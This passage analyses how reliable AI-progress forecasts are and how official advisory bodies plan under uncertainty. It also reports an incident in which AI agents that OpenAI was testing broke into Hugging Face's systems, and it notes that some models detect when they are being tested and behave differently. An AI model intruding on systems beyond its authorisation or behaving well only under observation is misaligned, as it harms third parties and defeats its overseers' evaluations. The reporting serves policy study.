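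Reactions are more likely to affect longer forecasts because most of them take time. A legislature needs months or years to pass a law, and a new data centre takes a while to build. But some reactions are much faster, and a decision like OpenAI's to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra can upset even a forecast for the next few months.

Political reactions may also be harder to forecast than the technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) points to Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that would write notes to themselves and then turn into agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological versions. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, China centralises its AI companies' work by mid-2026,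 but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

Nardo argues that politics, the economy and relations between countries will increasingly decide what happens with AI. No one can tell from a graph of past progress whether the US and China will negotiate, or whether a crisis over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. This is plausible, but the record comes from one forecaster, Kokotajlo, who became well known largely because his technical forecasts had come true. Nardo also takes the vaguer dates in *AI 2027* as a sign that forecasting has become harder, but they could equally show that the later team was more honest about its uncertainty.

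### When distance matters less

Some quantities change so slowly that a forecast's error can more than double and still be small. For example, most of the power stations that will run in 2029 already exist. If s and v are both 0.02 doublings instead of 0.5, the typical error still grows by a factor of about 2.4 between one year and three, but only from 2% to 5%. The forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons that Tetlock and colleagues scored were also about things that change slowly.

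Average growth can even become easier to forecast with distance, because good and bad years offset each other. In the simple error model, the typical error in the average yearly growth is

√(s² + v²/t)

If s and v are both half a doubling, the error in the forecast of average yearly growth falls from 0.71 doublings a year over one year to 0.58 over three. The error in the forecast of the final level still grows, because the remaining error in the growth rate repeats every year.

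Questions of the form "will it happen by this date?" behave differently again. They are hardest around the date at which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder shows this. If his probabilities were right, he could expect these Brier scores:

| Deadline | Time from the forecast | Probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 5 months | 10% | 0.09 |
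| November 2027 | 15 months | 50% | 0.25 |
| April 2030 | 44 months | 90% | 0.09 |

For him the question about 2030 was no harder than the one about the coming January, because an event in either 2027 or 2028 would count as "yes" by 2030, so the exact year hardly matters. But this helps only someone with good reason to think the event will happen at all. Lifland's estimate of the chance that it would have happened reached 90% only for October 2070, so he could not treat the question about 2030 as easy.

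General predictions can also hold up longer than precise ones. In March 2025, Todd predicted that four drivers of progress, including larger training runs and giving models more time to think, would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but his figures for the end of 2026, which he thought would continue the trend, were too low.

### Is even one year hard now?

Todd's miss may mean that the first year is now harder to forecast than the sprint comparison suggests. Cotra had a similar experience in 2026. In January, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, she forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

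By November the best public models had reached about 40 hours, or a working week. That is at the upper end of her January range and about 0.7 doublings above her median. Her error is therefore close to the typical one-year error in the simple model, and it doesn't show that one-year forecasts have become unreliable. Her correction in March may have been too large.

The AI Futures Project had a worse surprise over a much shorter time. In August, Lifland and colleagues tried three methods for dating the Automated Coder and found it somewhat encouraging that the results were similar. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave an even chance of an SAR before 2029. Less than three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, the whole group moved to 2027. The August forecast may still turn out to be better than the November one, but forecasters who change their dates this much in three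 months can't be very sure what will happen a year ahead.

How hard it is to forecast the first year depends on how strong the feedback is. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, growth over the year is only slightly above the ordinary eightfold. If each doubling takes 30% less time, capability doubles about 6.5 times in the year, growing 88-fold, and the formula breaks down after 13 months. A one-year forecast would then be about as difficult as a three-year forecast under ordinary growth. METR's published evidence is too imprecise to show which case is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz, who takes fast progress very seriously, says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

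The answer also depends on whether AI researchers still have to wait for chips. If they do, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, forecasters can still use orders and construction sites to estimate roughly how much progress the next year can bring. If AI can find better algorithms without many more experiments, the chips already on order will be a much weaker guide to the year ahead.

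## How have official advisory bodies handled the uncertainty?

The official bodies that advise governments on AI have mostly described a range of possible futures, usually for 2030, instead of making forecasts. They leave readers to judge how likely each future is.

The OECD published its scenarios, by Hobbs and colleagues, in February 2026. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has produced two sets, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). At a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The newest body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa.

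| Body | Method | Range | Probabilities | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Research review, nine interviews, trend lines | 2030 | None | Four months from last evidence to publication |
| Government Office for Science | Expert workshops, combinations of key uncertainties | 2030 | None | First set took over a year to appear, second set replaced it 14 months later |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Research review by about 100 experts | Pace of further progress | A range in words | Yearly, with an update in between |
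| UN panel | Broad consensus of 40 experts | Short, medium and long term, without dates | None for AI's abilities | First report within five months of appointment |

The British office wrote its first set more than six years before 2030, and even the second set describes a time about four years ahead. Neither is much help to a planner who wants to know about the end of 2027.

### The OECD's four scenarios

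Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts (including Bengio and Stuart Russell), and extended past trends to make the scenarios concrete. An OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts.

Their evidence stopped in October 2025. By then AI had achieved gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad and then at the world finals of a university programming contest. In a test of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders rated the leading AI's work at least as good as a professional's 47.6% of the time. But AI solved only about 20% of the problems on FrontierMath, and trials of coding assistants had mixed results. Two found gains of 26% and 30%, while a third found that the tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

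From this mixed evidence, Hobbs and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out any of four scenarios. For each, they gave a historical parallel and an assumption about METR's task time horizon. The table shows the length of software task that AI would complete half the time. The last column is calculated from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, counting from October 2025 and assuming the first doubling takes seven months.

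| Scenario | Historical parallel | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 | Reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Airliner speeds after 1960 | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | Never |
| Progress slows | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Mid-2029 |
| Progress continues | Moore's law | Constant doubling time | 24 days | Early 2028 |
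| Progress accelerates | The falling cost of DNA sequencing | Each doubling is 10% faster | Over a month | Late 2027 |

A "day" here seems to mean 24 hours of work. Eight doublings from GPT-5's level give about 585 hours, which is 24 full days or 73 eight-hour working days. Readers who take the "2 days" in the slow scenario to mean two working days will think of 16 hours instead of 48, and so underestimate the scenario by a factor of three.

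The interviewed experts' expectations for 2030 matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The experts had little confidence that they could predict when any particular capability would arrive. Hobbs and colleagues therefore did not rank the scenarios or give them probabilities.

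AI's progress on software tasks has since been faster than in all four scenarios. When the OECD published them in February 2026, METR's estimate for the best model was already above the level at which one scenario had progress stalling until 2030. Even the bottom of the estimate's wide confidence interval was above that level. By November the best public models had reached time horizons of about 40 hours, a year earlier than in the fastest scenario. Part of the gap exists because METR changed its test tasks, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. If the fastest scenario had started from that higher figure, AI would still be about eight months ahead of it.

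AI has also already exceeded the "stalls" scenario in mathematics. In that scenario, AI can do some university-level mathematics in 2030, but AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in 2026.

The scenarios also cover robots, vision and social skills, where progress may be much slower. Hobbs and colleagues included a variant called "Digital-Only AI", in which AI is strong at tasks done on a computer but weak in the physical world. This variant may be closer to the AI of late 2026 than any of the four main scenarios.

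Progress could still stall. Hobbs and colleagues mention the possibility of rapid advances until 2027 followed by a plateau. But a plateau that began now would leave AI able to do a week's work. "Progress stalls" is therefore still usable as a low case, but its figure should be a week's work instead of four hours'.

### How the British scenarios aged

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios quickly, for the November 2023 summit, after consulting more than 70 experts. It chose five factors that were important and uncertain: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its use and world politics. The office took two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five.

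The report carries the date January 2024, but the public could not read it until April 2025. It included a warning that parts might soon become dated. The office replaced it on 15 June 2026 and listed the changes in an annex:

| First set | Second set | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption cut from 2 to 1, and AI no longer conclusively disappoints |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability cut from 3 to 1, with more on the benefits of open models |
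| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety cut from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | A new scenario, Augmented Growth, takes its place |

The office kept all five uncertainties and made job losses a sixth, but it rewrote everything else, including the stories. This suggests that in 2023 experts could already tell which questions would matter, even though they could not answer them.

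The scores run from 1 to 5, but readers can't compare capability scores between the two sets, because even a 1 in the new set means AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026. Progress doesn't stop in any of the new scenarios, although the OECD had called a plateau plausible only four months earlier. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, was among the outside experts who advised the office. The office was right to drop a plateau at the 2023 level, but it had less reason to drop one at the 2026 level, because rapid progress so far does not show that progress will continue. A department that counts on AI to cut its costs would want to test its plans against a plateau at the 2026 level.

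The changed safety score turned out to be well judged. In the first set of scenarios, the most dangerous accidents came from open models that anyone could download, and the scenario with advanced AI controlled by a few companies scored 4 out of 5 for safety. Take-Off instead combines very capable AI and tight control by a few organisations with poor safety. A month after it appeared, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The incident was far less serious than anything in Take-Off, but it involved a leading company's own models, not open ones.

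Other parts of the new scenarios were out of date within months. In the two slow scenarios, AI can do software tasks by 2030 that take a person days, but it cannot drive scientific breakthroughs by itself. AI had reached that level in software by November 2026, and in September it drove a breakthrough by itself, at least in mathematics. The office also treated American limits on access to the best models as a feature of the Take-Off scenario, or as something that might follow the Transformation Economy scenario in the 2030s. But the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models that same summer.

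Timing is a more basic weakness. In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and Take-Off and Transformation Economy reach full capability from 2029. The five futures therefore differ little in what AI can do before 2028, and a department cannot use any of them to test its plans against a take-off in 2027, which the AI Futures Project now expects unless someone slows development.

### The safety report and the UN panel

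The *International AI Safety Report* has a broader purpose than the scenarios and summarises research on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people could reduce the risks. DSIT, the British technology ministry, published an interim version before the first full edition of January 2025. A "Key Update" on reasoning models followed in October 2025, and the second edition came out on 3 February 2026.

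The first edition of the International AI Safety Report concluded that future progress could be anywhere from slow to extremely rapid. Almost any outcome would fit that range, so it doesn't help anyone choose between plans. The report's writing team also contributed to the OECD's scenarios, and Bengio, who leads the report, gave the OECD an interview and co-chairs the UN panel. The three bodies' agreement that a wide range of futures is possible is therefore weaker evidence than three independent conclusions would be.

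Bengio, the report's chair, was more useful on specific dangers. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session on 20 February where he said that, since the previous edition, AI agents had become able to work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all with less human oversight. Five months later, agents with those abilities attacked Hugging Face. Bengio had not given a date or a probability, but a company that took his warning seriously would have known what to check.

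The UN panel works faster. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February, as Euronews (2026) reported, and they released a preliminary report on 1 July. They also sorted AI's possible future into three periods:

- In the short term, they expect larger models, wide use of reasoning models and early agents that handle real-world tasks.
- The medium term brings coordinated networks of agents, AI that understands cause and effect, robots that use it, good tools for seeing inside models, and established rules.
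- In the long term, agents improve themselves and progress accelerates exponentially.

The report gives no dates for its medium-term forecast, so no one can score it. The forecast also groups together developments that are arriving at very different times. The agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof, ten weeks after the report came out, already look like the coordinated networks it places in the medium term. The established rules and good tools for seeing inside models that it places in the same period are still missing. A government that expected these safeguards to arrive along with the networks would be poorly prepared.

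The result was clearer when the panel did extend a trend. It noted that the length of some software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, and that at this rate agents would soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks, which they were doing by November.

On 21 September, the panel also published a short brief on a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face about two months earlier. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: an AI with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel separated what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in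 control.

This approach is sensible because regulators can look for the three conditions now, and a company can remove one of them, such as careless security, without knowing when the next model will arrive. But a government cannot learn from the brief whether it has one year to act or five.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have clear evidence of a risk may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for that evidence, it may come too late to act on.

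Whether a government has enough warning to act depends on how fast AI advances and how long the government's measure takes to come into effect. Suppose that clear signs of some danger appear once AI can do week-long tasks, and that the danger itself arrives two doublings later, when AI can do four-week tasks. The government has 14 months' warning if the doubling time is seven months, but only eight if it is four months. A law that takes a year to come into effect would be two months early in the first case and four months late in the second.

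AI also makes evidence harder to gather. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that governments mostly see the test results that companies choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. Some can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. Waiting does not guarantee better evidence, because tests may lose value faster than researchers can replace them.

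The panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. To get evidence sooner, it recommends tests in which AI has to carry out real work, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release, including reports of incidents. The attack on Hugging Face provided evidence that no laboratory test had. People were able to stop that attack, but a government cannot count on the first clear evidence of every danger being so mild.

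UN News (2026) reported that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" at the launch in July. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and its evidence doesn't support acting early on everything. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that take a long time to set up and are easy to withdraw. For example, a government can cancel a pointless incident-reporting requirement more easily than it can rebuild an industry it banned by mistake.

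### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

When scenarios come without probabilities, readers can plan for whichever one they find most comfortable. A ministry that would like to postpone spending can plan for Slow Burn, and the British office gives it no reason to think this is unwise. A miss also doesn't count against the people who wrote the scenarios. Software progress was faster than in any of the OECD's four paths, but Hobbs and colleagues never said how unlikely that was.

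Hobbs and colleagues gave no likelihoods because they thought the future was too uncertain. The Government Office for Science placed likelihoods outside the scope of its report. It argued that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, where people do not know the range of possible outcomes, and that neither more data nor calculation can remove this uncertainty. Its scenarios also overlap, since the real future will contain elements of several. They leave out anything the British government might do.

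Some of this is convincing. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario specifies an outcome for each of six uncertainties, and each outcome independently has a 50% chance, the chance of the whole story is

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

A reader who saw that figure might dismiss the scenario, even if something very similar was quite likely. The five scenarios also overlap, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%.

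But this argument applies to putting numbers on whole scenarios, not on measurable outcomes. The OECD could have asked its nine experts for the chances that the best model's time horizon at the end of 2027 would be under 10 hours, between 10 and 100, or above 100. These ranges do not overlap, and anyone could check the forecasts in early 2028. The UN panel did report such numbers for economic effects, citing a survey in which the median economist expected American productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, or by 1.9% to 2% if AI progress is rapid.

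The British office also overstates the point about data. New evidence did narrow the range of scenarios between its two sets, which is why the office dropped AI Disappoints from the second set. The annex describes a conclusive disappointment as "unlikely" and the new adoption score as the lowest plausible level. Both are judgments of probability, but "unlikely" could mean 5% to one reader and 30% to another.

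A stronger objection to giving numbers is that they might have been wrong. The OECD's experts expected progress to fall between "slows" and "continues", so in October 2025 they would probably have given acceleration a low probability. The LEAP panel did give numbers, which were often too low. A ministry that wants reassurance can find it in a 10% probability as easily as in a report that gives no probability.

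Scenarios without probabilities are good enough for deciding on cheap precautions but not expensive ones. A measure that costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage is worth buying if the damage is more than 1% likely, so it is almost enough to know that the scenario is plausible. If the measure costs £400 million, the damage has to be more than 40% likely, and "plausible" could mean either 5% or 60%. RAND's plausibility test for scenarios has the same limit.

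In the British report's one worked example, the health department tested its plans against the three scenarios with the most capable AI, which were Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This does not support the fear that readers will choose the most comfortable scenarios. The department said that the question for health and care was how the country would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. But in treating high capability as certain, the department supplied a probability that the report had left out. It did not test its plans against the two scenarios in which AI falls short, which would also be hard for a health service that had planned on AI's help.

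## How should an advisory body plan when its longer forecasts are weak?

An advisory body can start from the decisions it has to advise on and the time each one needs, then rely on forecasts only as far ahead as they have proved useful. In RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, the fullest public guidance on this, Sarma and colleagues argue that policymakers should ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Defence planners already work this way when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

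Sarma and colleagues also rate the common signals of AI progress by how consistent and independent they are. They rate trends in computing power and investment "high", along with the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws "medium", and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact "low". Although the ratings don't measure how well a signal predicts, they suggest that an advisory body can plan on more computing power but should be wary of planning on a specific date.

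### A planning procedure

RAND's report offers principles more than a procedure. The last column of the table is inferred partly from those principles and partly from how past forecasts turned out.

| Step | RAND's advice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| List the decisions | Link forecasts to choices, and match timing to the policy area | Write down each measure's lead time and latest safe starting date |
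| Forecast one year ahead | Hold frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away | Publish probabilities, and revise them at least every quarter |
| Use scenarios after that | Prepare for plausible, consequential futures, including inconvenient ones | Use them for two to three years ahead and beyond |
| Set triggers | Tie reassessment to observable events | Name who decides whether the event has happened, and by when the body must respond |
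| Set an expiry date | None | Print it on every report |
| Score past forecasts | Track forecasters' accuracy | Publish the body's own scores, including its misses |
| Record dissent | Value structured disagreement above consensus | Print the dissenters' probabilities and reasons |

The list of decisions comes first because some measures depend on forecasts much more than others. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and training continuously, regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but only if the systems to deliver it already exist, and improving unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work.

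An official who hears that a harmful event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a policy would change that chance. An advisory body should therefore ask its forecasters how likely the event is with the policy and how likely it is without it.

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. The quarterly interval is an inference from the pace of progress. If the task time horizon doubles every four months, a year-old measurement is too low by a factor of eight, and a three-month-old measurement by a factor of about 1.7.

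Expiry dates matter because official scenarios have gone out of date within months. Companies also revise their documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, was the fifth version in less than five months. A sensible rule would be for numerical forecasts to expire after three months and scenarios after a year, or sooner if a trigger is met. Advice to wait should expire on the last day when starting would still be safe. Officials should not use an expired report to justify new decisions, but existing safeguards should stay in force. Otherwise, a delay in the next report would remove them by accident.

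Some evidence suggests that forecasters can improve. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The experiment doesn't show that scoring the forecasts caused the improvement.

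### When a decision cannot wait for the trigger

The central rule is that if a measure's lead time is longer than the warning likely to be available, the decision cannot wait for the trigger. Suppose that harm becomes possible W months after the trigger event. If the body needs D months to confirm the event and decide, and the measure then has a lead time of L months, waiting is safe only when

D + L ≤ W

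This rule is also an inference, though Sarma and colleagues come close to it when they warn that the most important decisions may have to be made before the evidence is available. For many measures, it matters whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030, although they call this "a distinction of limited operational consequence". An 18-month project that starts in December 2026 finishes in June 2028, which is too late for AGI in 2027 but well before AGI in 2030.

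Planners can easily overlook the time it takes to confirm that an event has happened. METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, but it didn't publish that judgment until 5 November. A government that waited for independent confirmation would have lost almost four months.

An illustrative example shows how much the warning matters. A safeguard costs 1 unit and takes 18 months to build. If a certain danger arises and the safeguard is missing, the loss is 10 units. If the safeguard is ready in time, it prevents the whole loss. Let p be the chance that the danger arises after the safeguard could be ready. Building now costs 1 unit, while never building costs 10p on average, so building pays when

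10p > 1, or p > 10%

The body's other option is to wait for a trigger and build then. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance of need | Build now | Wait, with 6 months' warning | Wait, with 24 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

If the trigger gives 24 months' warning, the body has six months to confirm it and decide, and pays for the safeguard only if the danger is coming. Waiting is therefore cheaper unless the danger is certain. If the trigger gives six months' warning, the safeguard would be at least a year late, so the trigger is useless for this decision and the 10% rule applies.

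Usually nobody knows how long the warning will be. If q is the chance that it will be long enough, waiting costs p × (10 − 9q) on average, and building now pays when

p > 1 / (10 − 9q)

If the chance of a long enough warning is 50%, a danger must be at least 18% likely to justify building now, up from 10%. If the chance is 90%, the threshold rises to 53%. So a body can wait on most dangers if it is confident of a long warning, but even odds of one barely change the decision.

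The body may also be able to shorten the lead time. Suppose that design, permits and training take the first 14 months and cost 0.2 units, while construction takes another four months and costs 0.8. If the body does the first part now, six months' warning leaves two months to decide and four to build. The expected cost is 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the chance of need. At a 20% chance, that is 0.36 units, compared with 1 for building everything now and 2 for waiting. Preparing this way has a lower expected cost than waiting whenever the chance of need is above about 2%.

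The one-year forecast is often enough for measures with lead times well under a year. A measure with an 18-month lead time depends on the less reliable forecasts two to three years ahead. But as the example shows, the body needs them only to judge whether the chance is above or below 10%, which is much easier than predicting a date.

Disagreement among forecasters matters most when their estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ege Erdil's 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo's more than 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 both seem to be above it. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, when an 18-month safeguard would still be unfinished, so his forecast may support a quicker measure instead. Readers would miss this if a report gave only the average of the two probabilities.

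### Has AI passed RAND's sample triggers?

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of a trigger: AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Either should make planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

The first is close. The 50% task time horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2024, according to the Government Office for Science, and is now about 40 hours. One more doubling would bring it to 80 hours, or two working weeks. That would happen by March 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by June 2027 if it doubles every seven.

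But RAND doesn't specify a success rate. If the 80% time horizon is now roughly seven hours, it must double about three and a half times to reach 80 hours, which would take until early 2028 at the faster rate and late 2028 at the slower one. The same trigger could therefore be met next spring or more than a year and a half later, depending partly on which success rate is used.

The measure also lacked long enough tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used another index to estimate Mythos's time horizon at about 40 hours, when the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. A better trigger would specify the success rate, the evaluator and the kind of work. It should also count a model from the day most of the developer's staff can use it, because a model may reach the threshold before its release.

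The second trigger depends even more on definitions. METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. A rough way to estimate the share is to ask how much of researchers' old working time AI has removed. If it removes a share a, they get through the old work

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast, so removing half the time doubles their speed. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold increase in labour would mean that 90% of the old time has gone. Ryan Greenblatt's 1.7 in the spring would mean 41%. On this reading, Anthropic passed RAND's 50% mark between the spring and the autumn, if Cotra is roughly right.

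Saving time is not the same as automation, and the staff's 12-fold figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, according to Brinsa. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people still lead it now.

Neither trigger has clearly been met on its strictest reading, but the second has probably been met on a looser one. That is enough for a trigger that only requires planners to think again. A plan that rules out AI-run research before 2030 needs revising now, because the review takes little work and settling whether the trigger's exact wording has been met could take months.

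### Triggers can be ignored or passed too fast

Sarma and colleagues recommend using triggers only to prompt a reassessment. They are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what they mean, and the right response depends on circumstances. They also note that AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, without any single milestone changing policy much.

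In its 2023 policy, Anthropic took a stricter approach and promised stronger safeguards if a model reached preset levels of ability. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that these levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

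The policy had some effect. When in doubt, Anthropic applied the safeguards, and other companies adopted similar policies. But Anthropic's uncertainty was a weak argument for others to act, and governments moved slowly. In February 2026 the company replaced some of its commitments with public goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, predicted that some people would be upset at the loss of "hard commitments", and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

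Anthropic's current threshold for automated research still leaves much to judgment. It is met if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, or if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If computing power and better algorithms together used to give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic decides whether either condition has been met. Even then, it treats the strictest measures, such as protecting models from theft by leading states, as recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone.

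An advisory body can avoid some of these weaknesses by having someone other than the company concerned decide whether a threshold has been passed, and by setting the required confidence according to the costs. In the example above, building is worthwhile at a 10% chance of need, so waiting for near-certainty that the trigger event has happened would make no sense.

Combining indicators helps too. Suppose three indicators each detect a real change 80% of the time and give a false alarm 20% of the time. If the body acts when at least two agree, it detects about 90% of real changes and has a false alarm about 10% of the time. This assumes the indicators' errors are independent, but three indicators built on the same company's data could all be wrong together.

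A trigger may be passed too fast for a government to work out its response afterwards, so some decisions should be made in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual processes. A fast procedure is better agreed while there is still time to argue about it. For example, a government could decide that a temporary safeguard starts 30 days after a trigger is passed unless a minister publishes reasons for stopping it.

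An advisory body cannot force a government to act, but it can show when the government has not acted by publishing the trigger, the date it was met and how the government responded.

### Early action can be wasted or misdirected

Sarma and colleagues take seriously the argument, which Stuart Russell also makes, that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early, but they warn against pushing it too far. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open models, hamper defensive uses of AI and prevent research whose loss can't be measured. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and come later.

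If the safeguard has only a 50% chance of working, building it is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20%, rather than above 10%. If it also causes 1 unit of side effects, that threshold rises to 40%. A safeguard designed for today's language models could easily have such a low chance of working if AGI needs new ideas.

The opposite mistake is to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If the loss is a million units instead of ten, then under the rule any 1-unit safeguard is worth buying if it has a better than one-in-a-million chance of preventing the loss, and nobody can estimate such chances well. Sarma and colleagues also object that people can justify almost any spending by appealing to catastrophe. A body with a limited budget should compare safeguards with one another and check the evidence that each would reduce the risk.

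Weak longer forecasts favour measures that are useful however AI develops. RAND's examples are technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. These also cost less than most regulation, and governments can redirect trained staff when the technology changes.

### Forecasts from AI companies may be self-interested

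Companies have reasons to err in both directions. Rapid progress attracts investors, but admitting to it may invite regulation or trigger a company's own safety commitments. An outsider therefore can't correct for self-interest by lowering every company forecast. That would have made recent forecasts less accurate, because company leaders predicted the past 18 months better than most experts did.

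Outside review is more useful. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found that such a speed-up was probably happening.

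A review is limited when the company under review controls the evidence. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and its team was not unanimous. METR said, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that Anthropic's redactions force readers to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. If the details really would help competitors, that is a reason to show them to a government in confidence rather than to nobody. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena them.

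Benchmarks have had similar problems. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. They want forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies they study, and companies to record their use of AI in research in a standard form that they could share securely. Their own report is also connected to the companies, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised.

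A body without the power to demand data can still publish a list of what it requested and what it received. It can also give two versions of each forecast, one with the evidence that only a company has seen and one without it. If both versions lead to the same decision, the decision doesn't depend on whether the company was honest.

### Would the plan survive both fast and slow progress?

Mowshowitz proposes a simple test. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, and so is one that assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. An advisory body can apply the test to each measure before looking at the plan as a whole. These examples are illustrative:

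| Measure | If AI takes over AI research in 2027 | If progress stalls at week-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A law that takes effect in 2029 | Too late | Useful, with time to improve it |
| An emergency fund that runs out in 2027 | Useful | Gone before a later need |
| A team that tests new models | Useful if it is already working | Useful, and easy to shrink |
| Retraining that begins after job losses | Probably overwhelmed | Useful if the administration is ready |

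A measure that fails on one side can still belong in the plan if another measure covers the gap. For example, the government could pass the 2029 law and use temporary powers until then. A plan made up only of such laws would fail the test, even if each law was good.

The fast case is harder to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues admit many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right, and they advise starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly. They also think planning for more difficult futures often produces tools that work in easier ones. Unlike the emergency fund, the testing team is such a tool.

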